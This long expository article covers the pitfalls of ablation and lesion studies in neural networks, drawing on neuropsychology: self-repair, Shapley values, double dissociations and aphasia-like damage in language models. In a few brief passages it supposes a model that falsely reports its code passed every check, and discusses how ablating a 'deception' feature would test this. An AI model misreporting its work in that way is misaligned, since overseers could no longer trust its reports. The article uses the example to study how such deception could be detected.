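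In real models, one source of such trouble is normalisation. Just before a model computes its logits, it divides its internal state by a number proportional to the size of that state. If an ablation shrinks the state, the divisor shrinks too, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked this out for attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For a head with nothing but normalisation after it, the correct token's logit changes by

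$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

*S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. *DE* is the head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the ablation reduces the direct effect to zero and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the head looks less important than it was. If *S*/*S*′ is 1.06, the change is 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit.

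Rushing and Nanda saw improvements like this when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. For another head in that layer, they looked at the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91 per cent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value as a dose and compares the doses that zero and the mean give the same component. It also cites earlier findings that the choice of ablation changes which components a researcher identifies as responsible.

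SAE features are also hard to remove one at a time, because their directions overlap. In the toy case with three features and two neurons, ablating B when its activation is 2 raises the encoder's weighted sums for A and C by 1 each. If A was already active, it now looks more active.

Resample ablation is usually the safest of the three because it keeps the component's output within its normal range. But the replacement output can still be inconsistent with the model's other activations, and the result depends on which input the replacement comes from. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the results varied substantially.

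### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even if the removal was clean and the behaviour depended on the component, it doesn't follow that the component performs the behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the console could still draw the first frame of each game.

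| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

According to the lesion argument, some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If a transistor carried a digit in long additions, and only Donkey Kong performed such an addition before its first frame, disabling the transistor would stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" would fit all three results. But it implies that a fourth game would run without the transistor, whereas "carries a digit" implies that the game would fail if it needed long additions.

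The lesions were also cruder than removal. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on and could cause damage that removing it would not. The test stopped at the first frame, so some of the 1,565 apparently harmless lesions might have broken the game later.

Jonas and Kording's processor experiment shows that a component can be necessary for exactly one of the tested behaviours without being specialised for it. A researcher who sees only the lesion results can't tell whether such a component is specialised. This holds even if a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain or a language model. Engineers built it to run any program, so parts devoted to one game would be surprising. Jonas and Kording accept that brains are far more specialised than the chip and warn against generalising too quickly. They suggest controlling what the processor is doing during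 the test. For example, if it performed the same sum at every step, a failure would point to the parts that add.

A model might falsely report that its code passed every check. If the false report disappears when a researcher ablates the feature labeled "deception", the model may need that feature to deceive, or to write any report on test results. Ablating the feature while the model writes honest reports would help distinguish these two explanations.

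### How specific the damage is

Researchers can put a number on this comparison. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, defines ablation specificity as

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

If an ablation lowers the target by 0.8 and moves the other outputs by 0.005 on average, its specificity is 160. A value near 1 means the ablation changed the other outputs, on average, about as much as the target.

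Bal measured specificity in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest direction. A match counted if the cosine similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Bal then activated one true feature at a time, ablated its match and recorded the effect on every output.

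| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| True features with a close match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Close matches that were never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity (95% interval) | 134 (107–167) | 68 (22–106) |

Most close matches had very specific effects, which is good news for SAEs in an easy setting. (The abstract gives a much worse figure, 77 per cent inactive for a degraded SAE. That comes from an earlier run and counts the best match for all 22 features, most of which were not close enough to pass the test.)

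On a published SAE for GPT-2 small, the results were far weaker. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and found a match for only seven, even after lowering the threshold to 0.5. The median specificity was 1.6, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so ablating a typical match moved the concept's own words only slightly more than words for other concepts. This is limited evidence because it comes from only seven features in one layer. Bal also had to estimate the true directions from the prompts, and errors in those estimates would make the matches worse.

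High specificity doesn't solve the problem of the Donkey Kong transistor. Disabling the transistor stops one game and leaves the other two untouched, so its specificity is infinite. But specificity covers only the outputs that the researcher thought to compare. The list of outputs is complete for Bal's toy network, but nobody has a complete list for a language model.

An ablation can have no effect simply because the feature was inactive. In the good SAE, both matches that were never active had a cosine similarity above 0.999. The toy network had stored pairs of features on a single axis, pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each axis. Its encoder sets negative values to zero, so the SAE feature activates for one member of the pair and never for the other. Ablating it when only the other member is present subtracts nothing. Bal therefore reports, with every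 ablation result, how often the feature was active.

### Components with a backup

A component can also be active, do useful work and leave no gap when it goes. Suppose that two components each compute the right answer, so that *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 1, and the output is

$$y = \max(h_1, h_2)$$

Suppose a model has two components and an output *y* that equals 1. Setting either component to zero leaves *y* at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Someone who ablated only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

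Game theory has a way to divide the credit. The Shapley value imagines adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part adds when its turn comes:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of components, *R* is an ordering of them, *S*ᵢ(*R*) is the set of components that come before component *i* in that ordering, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the components in *S* are intact. With two components, *h*₁ and *h*₂, there are two orderings. In each, the first component raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each component has a Shapley value of one half.

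Both of these components do the same thing whether or not the other is there. McGrath and colleagues found something less expected in language models, where later components change what they do after an ablation. Their simplest model of this adds a backup *b* to the component's output *x*:

$$y = x + b$$

The backup *b* is 0 when the component *x* equals the input *u*, and *u* when they differ. In a normal run they are equal, so *b* is 0 and the output is *u*. If a researcher sets *x* to 0, *b* becomes *u* and the output stays the same. The researcher could not have identified *b* as a backup from its activation before the ablation.

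"The Hydra Effect" examines a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, it compares the layer's direct effect on the top-scoring token's score with how much that score fell when the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct effect. One would expect it to fall by at least as much, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of whatever they used from it.

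In one example, ablating the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading token also lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest around the middle of the network, where they offset about 70 per cent of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model was trained without dropout, so the effect can't be attributed to that method, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

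Rushing and Nanda then looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was rarely complete, and for the same head it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the original contribution on the next. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from normalisation alone, where the divisor shrinks and the other contributions grow as a result, without any component compensating for the missing head.

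True backups are hard to find with single ablations because they do little until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small on the well-studied task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three heads do most of the copying of the name, and earlier research had identified eight backups. Ranking the other 141 heads by single ablation barely separated the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Ranking them by how much their importance grew when the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. However, this method can find backups only for main heads that the researcher already knows.

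Self-repair makes a safety test hard to interpret when ablating a feature doesn't change the model's behavior. If the model still makes its false statement without the "deception" feature, the feature may have played no part in it, or later layers may have compensated for its removal. Measuring the feature's direct effect helps distinguish these cases, because a large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of compensation.

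### When a second lesion undoes the first

Brain damage has similarly confusing effects. An injury can disturb regions far from it, which neurologists call diaschisis, so a patient may lose an ability even though the tissue that supports it is intact. The closest equivalent in a language model is what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, in which ablating one component makes later ones perform worse. Further damage can even help. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the Sprague effect, first seen in cats, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision and a second lesion, to the superior colliculus on the opposite side of the midbrain, partly restores it.

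Patients' brains also reorganise after an injury, which makes such cases hard to explain. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, reproduced the effect in a network whose weights never changed. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played Space Invaders, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a person. They removed each neuron and each connection in turn and had the damaged network play thousands of games after each removal.

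Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference, but removing just one of those connections, the one from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion.

| Removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Neuron 0 and all its connections | Little |
| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Largest loss of any single lesion |
| The connection from input −4 to neuron 0 | Little |
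| Both of those connections | Little, because the second lesion undoes the first |

Each output neuron stands for an action, and neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. Input −4 excites neuron 0, and the neuron's self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 overpowers the other output neurons, and the player freezes while the aliens shoot. Cutting the input from −4 as well removes the excitation, so the inhibition is no longer needed. Removing the whole neuron also prevents the freeze.

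A researcher would have judged neuron 0 unimportant after ablating only neurons, but central to playing the game after ablating only connections. Its self-connection cancels a harmful input, so "the self-connection plays Space Invaders" would be a poor description.

### Removing many parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag argue that lesioning one part at a time gives biased results, and that researchers should lesion parts in combination and calculate Shapley values. This method revealed two facts that single lesions had missed. Neuron 0 was the most important neuron, almost entirely because of its self-connection, and input −4 had a negative value, meaning that on average the network played worse with it than without it.

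With *n* parts there are 2ⁿ combinations to test, which is 524,288 for the 19 neurons and over two thousand trillion for the 51 connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders instead, which still required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Zavaglia and colleagues say sampling is practical for up to about 100 parts. In the large SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, up to about 300 features are active at a typical token. Sampling 1,000 orders of 300 features would take roughly 300,000 runs of the model to analyse one token.

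Sampling does not reduce the problem of unnatural states. In a random order, on average half of the other parts are missing when a given part's turn comes. A Shapley value for one of 300 features would therefore rest mostly on runs in which the model had lost a large share of its active features, and nobody knows whether its later layers behave normally in that condition. The value measures a part's average importance across many damaged networks. This can differ from the part's function, meaning what it contributes when the network runs normally, as it did for neuron 0. Fakhar and Hilgetag themselves say that Shapley values do not reveal mechanisms, and they worked out what neuron 0 was doing by following its activations and connections.

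A single number per part also hides how the parts combine. Compare the backup example with one in which both components are needed, *y* = min(*h*₁, *h*₂):

| Output | Both intact | One removed | Both removed | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*h*₁, *h*₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| min(*h*₁, *h*₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | +1 |

The Shapley values are identical, although in one case either component will do and in the other neither is any use alone. To tell the cases apart, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculate an interaction for each pair:

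$$I_{ij} = \gamma_{(ij)} - \gamma_{i \mid j\ \text{removed}} - \gamma_{j \mid i\ \text{removed}}$$

The first term is the value of the pair treated as one part. For the maximum, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a sign of overlap. For the minimum, it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the Space Invaders network, the strongest positive interaction was between the self-connection and the connection from −4. Measuring pairs takes so much computation that the researchers cut their sample from 1,000 orders to 100. A table of pairs can still miss features that matter only as a group of three.

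### Weak activations with large effects

A component's activity can be a misleading shortcut for estimating its importance. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, tested whether neurons' activity matched their contributions to a network's output. They trained a network with 36 hidden neurons to continue a chaotic series of numbers, then removed neurons in many combinations to calculate what each contributed to the output at every moment. One neuron's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, so it looked silent on a plot, but its contribution was clearly visible.

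An activation's effect on the output depends on what later parts of the network multiply it by. An activation of 0.007 with an outgoing weight of 1,000 adds 7 to the output, while an activation of 5 with a weight of 0.01 adds 0.05. In the trained network, the activation of the neuron with the largest outgoing weight varied little, but its contribution to the output varied widely. The reverse was true of the neuron with the smallest weight.

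There are two correct ways to count a neuron's contribution to this network's output. The output is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times its outgoing weight, and each product measures what that neuron passes on during the run. The Shapley contributions also add up exactly to the output, but they measure how much removing a neuron changes the output across many combinations of lesions. They divide the total differently because removing one neuron changes the activations of the others.

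A component's activity can also track something that the component has no direct role in. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they showed directly helped set that brightness. An automated labelling pipeline would probably have named these transistors after pixel brightness.

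### A test with 581 stroke patients

Neurologists can't choose their patients' lesions and seldom know which brain areas actually support an ability, so it is hard to tell how often lesion studies go wrong. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) combined real injuries with invented functions. They took scans of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and stipulated that one area, or a pair of areas, supported some ability. From each patient's damage they calculated how well that patient would perform. They then used four methods to analyze the lesions and scores, and checked which areas each one identified as supporting the ability.

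Lesion-symptom correlation and lesion-symptom mapping consider one area at a time. The other two methods consider all areas together. Multi-area pattern prediction uses machine learning to find areas that help predict scores, and the last method estimates Shapley values. The table gives the percentage of areas each method classified correctly.

| Invented function | Correlation | Mapping | Pattern prediction | Shapley values |
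|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all or nothing | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, by degree of damage | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Two areas, either sufficient, all or nothing | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas, averaged, by degree of damage | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

In the simplest case, mapping always found the right area, but it also wrongly identified about 21 of the 40 uninvolved areas. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so areas with a shared supply tend to be damaged together, and an area can appear responsible because its neighbour is. Correcting for lesion size raised mapping's accuracy from 48 to 71 per cent. The joint methods do better because an area that is only ever damaged along with the responsible one adds nothing to the prediction.

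These figures may slightly overstate how well the joint methods work. The researchers trained them in two or three ways and kept the more accurate results. If they measured accuracy by how well the methods found the true areas, a clinician could not do the same, because the true areas would be unknown. The joint methods' advantage also shrank when two areas made graded contributions to the same function, although they still assigned most of the credit to the right areas. The Shapley method assigned 19 per cent of the credit to the wrong areas, compared with 87 per cent for mapping.

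Interpretability researchers can remove any component they choose, without the limits that blood vessels place on where strokes do damage, but shared functions are a problem for them too, as self-repair shows. For one pair of areas that neurologists have linked to spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space, Zavaglia and colleagues again made the function depend on the average damage to both. The joint methods classified 26 and 33 per cent of areas correctly, compared with 22 and 29 per cent for the methods that take one area at a time.

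## What selective deficits show about separate components

When damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. The loss of the transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong is an example. In a double dissociation, two cases of damage each impair the task that the other spares. Neuropsychologists have often treated double dissociations as their best evidence that two abilities depend on separate components, and interpretability researchers have begun to look for them in neural networks. The strength of this evidence depends on several assumptions, some of which hold better for a language model than for a patient.

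### Lashley's rats and Teuber's argument

In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley described the effects of destroying parts of rats' cortex. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) quotes his main results. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any region, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50 per cent did not affect its ability to run a simpler one.

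A rat that had lost 30 per cent of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simple one. Lashley got the same result wherever he made the lesion, so the complex maze seems to have required more cortex rather than a particular piece of it. Someone who saw only one such rat might instead conclude that the missing tissue contained a component for complex mazes.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber applied this point to the temporal lobes. Damage there impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage spares the ability to tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may be specialised for vision, or visual discrimination may simply be easier to disturb.

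A patient can fail one task and pass another even when both depend on the same component. Suppose task A needs 80 per cent of the component's capacity and task B needs 40 per cent. An injury that leaves 60 per cent will make the patient fail A but not B. No injury to this component could cause the reverse, because any injury that leaves too little for B also leaves too little for A.

The same problem arises when a developer ablates part of a language model to remove its knowledge of dangerous chemistry. If the model then fails difficult questions about nerve agents but still answers easy questions about cooking, the ablation may have removed that knowledge, or it may have made the model slightly worse at everything, which shows up first on the hardest questions.

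Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who fails the touch task but passes the visual one. He named this combination double dissociation and wrote that "conclusive proof" required it.

### Why one resource cannot produce opposite deficits

Let *r* be the amount of the resource that an injury leaves, and let *a*(*r*) and *b*(*r*) be performance on the two tasks. Assume that neither ever falls as *r* rises. Now suppose that patient 1 does better than patient 2 on task A, and patient 2 does better than patient 1 on task B:

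$$a(r_1) > a(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad b(r_2) > b(r_1)$$

Since *a* never falls as *r* rises, patient 1 can do better on A only if *r*₁ is greater than *r*₂. By the same reasoning, patient 2 can do better on B only if *r*₂ is greater than *r*₁. These conditions cannot both be true, so different amounts of damage to one resource cannot explain the two patients' results.

The proof compares two patients on the same task. People often describe double dissociations by comparing two tasks within each patient, and then the proof fails, as the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed in 1988. Take a task A that survives moderate damage and then collapses, and a task B that declines steadily:

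| | Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 70% | 95% correct | 70% correct |
| Patient 2 | 20% | 5% correct | 20% correct |

A single resource can explain results that look like a pair of opposite deficits. For example, patient 1 may be better at task A than at task B, and patient 2 better at B than at A, while patient 1 does better than patient 2 on both tasks.

In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria shows this in a simulated network with 100 hidden units. He trained it on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which broke it, and presented some of each far more often than others. As he damaged the network more, it at first did better on common irregular items than on rare regular ones, but later did worse on the common irregular items than on the rare regular ones.

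The proof also assumes that more of the resource never makes performance worse. Suppose a language model has a component that promotes refusals. Having more of this component makes the model better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones that sound alarming. Removing this single component then produces a crossed pattern, in which the intact model does better on the first task and the altered model does better on the second.

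The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that the inference from double dissociation to separate modules is not valid in general. They proposed looking for a stronger pattern, which they called a reversed association and which takes at least three cases:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Patient 2 | 50% | 70% |
| Patient 3 | 80% | 40% |

From patient 1 to patient 2, both scores rise. From patient 2 to patient 3, A rises and B falls. If both scores depend on a single resource, and each only rises or only falls as that resource increases, then the steady rise in A means the resource changes in one direction across the three patients. B should then only rise or only fall. Because B does both, the pattern rules out such a resource, even one that harms performance on one of the tasks. Kadlec and van Rooij build on this framework in *Beyond Existence*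 to ask what else reversed associations can show about mental processes.

### What two opposite deficits leave open

Ruling out one resource is a long way from showing that each task has a component of its own. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describes a system with two modules that both tasks use. With the percentages from the earlier example, it works like this:

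| | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A needs | 80% | 40% |
| Task B needs | 40% | 80% |
| Task that fails if damage leaves 60% | A | B |

In a system with two modules, partial damage to module 1 might stop task A but spare task B, and partial damage to module 2 might do the opposite, even though removing either module entirely would make both tasks fail. This double dissociation is good evidence that damage can affect the two modules separately, but it doesn't show that either task can be done with only one of them.

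Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks that share almost everything, except that each depends on one tiny part the other does not use. Damage to these tiny parts can produce a double dissociation as extreme as one likes. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns but able to eat peanuts, and another may have the reverse pattern, but nobody concludes that people have a separate digestive system for each food. In a language model, one ablation might stop false reports and spare honest ones, while another does the reverse, because each disrupts a different small part that handles the final choice of words. The model could still use the same machinery to work out what to report in both cases.

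Chater shows that backup strategies can create a double dissociation between two tasks even when both normally use every part equally. People usually stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. An observer who saw only these results might conclude that writing uses only the right hand and fruit-picking only the legs.

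Artificial networks supply cases in which researchers know the whole structure. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artifical Neural Networks*, trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits. There was one exception: when the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 followed the exception. Removing single units and connections from the trained network had these effects:

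| Removed | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection from an input | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection from an input | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two connections give a clear double dissociation inside one small network that nobody divided into modules. Bullinaria and Chater warn against assigning functions to these parts on that basis, because a few crucial units can have a large effect on the output without performing any identifiable function by themselves, let alone the one the dissociation suggests.

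They also doubted that the result would carry over to larger networks, and it largely didn't. Bullinaria (2005) writes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the double dissociations turn into single ones once a network is large enough that no single unit matters much. Regular items then survive damage better than equally common irregular ones, because the network learned them more securely.

A model by David Plaut and Tim Shallice, which reads words by way of their meanings, makes it harder to defend the inference from selective deficits to separate components. One set of connections produces a rough version of a word's meaning, and another set, which forms a loop, refines it. Davies reports that removing 20 per cent of the first set severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70 per cent of the loop impaired concrete words more. Every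 connection helps to process both kinds of word, but concrete words have more features of meaning, so the loop can do more to correct a rough version of their meanings.

Bullinaria sees no conflict with his own results, because the two sets of connections do different jobs and contribute unequally to the two kinds of word. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a module. Plaut's model has two modules if a module is any part that makes a distinctive contribution, but none if a module must serve one task and not the other. Under the stricter definition, "the abstract-word component" would be a false label for the first set of connections. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* finds a similar problem in a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules even when it has them.

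### The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology

Despite these counterexamples, double dissociations have overturned theories. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM, a patient who had surgery on both temporal lobes, fitted this theory because he could repeat six digits in order but could not store new events. The theory also implied that nobody could have the reverse deficit, so when Tim Shallice first heard about KF, a patient with a severe head injury, he thought such a case was theoretically impossible. But when Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington studied KF, they found that he could recall only the first of two spoken digits, yet learned new pairs of words normally.

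KF's case counts against the older theory only if his injury left the rest of his memory working as it does in other people. Davies sets out three assumptions of this kind, drawing on the neuropsychologists Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart:

- **Modularity**: the mind consists of somewhat independent components.
- **Subtractivity**: damage can remove or impair components and the connections between them, but it cannot add new ones. Caramazza's version, which he calls transparency, is that the undamaged components carry on much as before.
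- **Universality**: all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way.

Coltheart also notes that selective deficits depend on how components are laid out in the brain. If every component were spread over the whole brain, almost any injury would damage all of them, so even a mind with separate components would rarely show a selective deficit.

### Which architectures could deficits distinguish?

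Glymour asks what researchers could learn if they tested every patient who would ever exist. He represents the mind as a diagram in which arrows lead from inputs through boxes to outputs. He begins with generous assumptions: all healthy people have the same diagram, damage only deletes boxes or arrows, an ability fails if any path it uses is cut, and every possible combination of deletions eventually turns up in some patient.

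One of his examples has two inputs and two outputs. If the inputs are heard and written words and the outputs are speech and writing, there are four abilities: repeating a heard word, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. In the simplest architecture, every path from input to output passes through one hub.

| Deleted | Abilities lost |
|---|---|
| Arrow from heard words to the hub | Repeating, dictation |
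| Arrow from written words to the hub | Reading aloud, copying |
| Arrow from the hub to speech | Repeating, reading aloud |
| Arrow from the hub to writing | Dictation, copying |
| The hub | All four |

In this architecture, no deletion or combination of deletions removes exactly one ability, so a patient who can't read aloud but can do the other three things refutes it. The true diagram must contain another path that is needed only for reading aloud. A single dissociation is enough here, and Glymour concludes that researchers should ask which combinations of abilities occur rather than whether a dissociation is single or double.

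He shows that researchers could eventually settle on the right diagram from a set of six like this one by always choosing the diagram that accounts for every deficit seen so far and allows the fewest others. They would never know that they had found it, because the next patient might show a new deficit. Some diagrams would remain impossible to tell apart however many patients were studied. For example, replacing one box with two in a row doesn't change which deficits are possible.

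Glymour then allows partial damage. Suppose that reading aloud demands more of the hub than the other abilities do. Slight damage to the hub would then stop only reading aloud, the deficit that had seemed to require another path. The same holds for each of the other three abilities, so the diagram with the hub can produce the same deficits as four of its rivals. Glymour calls the search for modules "hopeless" if researchers have only these assumptions. They would first need to know which abilities demand most from each component.

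### Davies's reply

Davies accepts that no pattern of deficits proves that two components exist, but he argues that neuropsychologists never needed such proof. Like other scientists, they were looking for the best explanation of the evidence, and a double dissociation can make one explanation more probable without ruling out the others.

He considers an experiment in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to form English plurals and past tenses, with no separate routes for regular and irregular words. They then made 13,720 damaged copies, removing a random 1 per cent of the connections from each. In 126 copies, regular verbs stayed at 95 per cent or more of their original accuracy while irregular verbs fell to half or less. One copy showed the reverse. A double dissociation can therefore arise from random damage to a single route, but the chance that two randomly chosen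 copies form one is tiny:

$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

If damage to a network with two routes produces double dissociations more often than this, finding one supports the theory of two routes. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. With *T*₂ for two routes, *T*₁ for one and *D* for the double dissociation,

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

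Davies illustrates this with invented probabilities for a simplified brain with only two locations. If there are two routes, each may have its own location, or both may be spread over the whole brain.

| Chance of a double dissociation | One route | Two routes, spread out | Two routes, one location each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions in different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Lesions in the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

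If all the possibilities are equally likely, the average chance of a double dissociation is 0.001 with one route and 0.0255 with two. Observing one therefore multiplies the odds that there are two routes by 25.5. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against two routes would end with about 4 to 1 against. Learning that the lesions were in different places raises the multiplier to 50.5, which supports Teuber's original requirement for separate lesion sites.

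The reply convincingly explains what double dissociations can show, but it makes their value depend on how researchers find them. The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to a pair chosen in advance. Anyone who searched all of Plunkett and Bandelow's 13,720 copies would have found a double dissociation, because 126 pairs formed one. An interpretability researcher who ablates a million SAE features and reports the most striking pair has the same problem. She should choose the pair using some of the data, test it on the rest, and run the same search on a network known to lack separate routes.

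### Do the assumptions hold for a frozen network?

The assumption of subtractivity looks much safer for a frozen network, whose weights no longer change, than for a patient, whose brain may reorganise before anyone tests it. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining small damaged networks could create, remove or reverse a dissociation. Testing an ablated language model without retraining it avoids these effects.

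The activations can still change after an ablation, as they do in self-repair. This adds no new component, so it fits Coltheart's wording, but the undamaged parts no longer work as they did before. Chater's backup problem can therefore also arise within a single run. Suppose that two components contribute equally to true and false reports. If later layers can make up for the loss of the first only in true reports, and for the loss of the second only in false ones, ablating each component separately will produce a double dissociation that reflects the backups.

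Universality holds perfectly for copies of one model, because a researcher can run both ablations on the same weights and the same inputs. Teuber needed two patients and had to assume that their brains had been alike before they were damaged. This matters because, as Davies shows, if the two routes could just as easily have swapped places between his two patients, knowing that the lesions were in different places would add no support for separate components.

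Models that share a design can still divide up the work differently. Plaut varied two training settings in a reading network with two pathways and found that they changed how much each pathway learned to do. As a result, the same lesion could cause a severe deficit in one network and a mild one in another. A double dissociation that combines ablations from two language models therefore needs separate evidence that both models divide up the work in the same way.

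Frozen networks also let researchers measure how much each ability needs from a component, as Glymour demands. A researcher can weaken the component by 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on, and plot performance on both tasks at each step. If performance on both tasks falls, but at different rates, the component serves both, and the selective deficit seen at one level of damage depends on where the researcher stopped. The curves would also show whether removing the component improves either task.

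The remaining assumption is modularity, which may not hold in a trained network. Even if separate components exist, they may not correspond to the neurons, layers or SAE features that researchers remove. Two recent studies lesioned very different units.

### Aphasia tests for language models

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, and its forms differ from patient to patient. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. Each lesion zeroed 25 to 100 per cent of the weights in one matrix of one layer. Some of these matrices belong to the layer's attention heads, and others to its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

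The researchers made 2,528 lesions and collected 112,426 outputs from 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a scene. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked every output for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery. One damaged model wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over, and another produced only "the, the, the".

At least one symptom appeared in a similar share of outputs after feed-forward lesions (59.4 per cent) and attention lesions (56.8 per cent). The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably. Between lesions of equal severity in the same layer and model, the largest difference was in unclear meaning, which was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward lesions.

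The eight largest differences that Roll and colleagues list all run the same way, with more symptoms after feed-forward lesions, so this is not a double dissociation. That pattern could arise if feed-forward lesions simply did more damage. But the profiles still differed when the researchers matched lesions by their total number of symptoms. With equal totals, some symptoms must be more common after attention lesions, so a difference in overall damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

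Symptoms also varied with the location of the lesion. Problems with grammar and meaning peaked after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word sounds peaked after damage about 60 per cent of the way through the model. Beyond about 70 per cent, lesions had almost no effect on the symptoms. Self-repair seems unlikely to explain this, since later layers have fewer layers after them to make up for a loss. However, the test may miss what late layers do.

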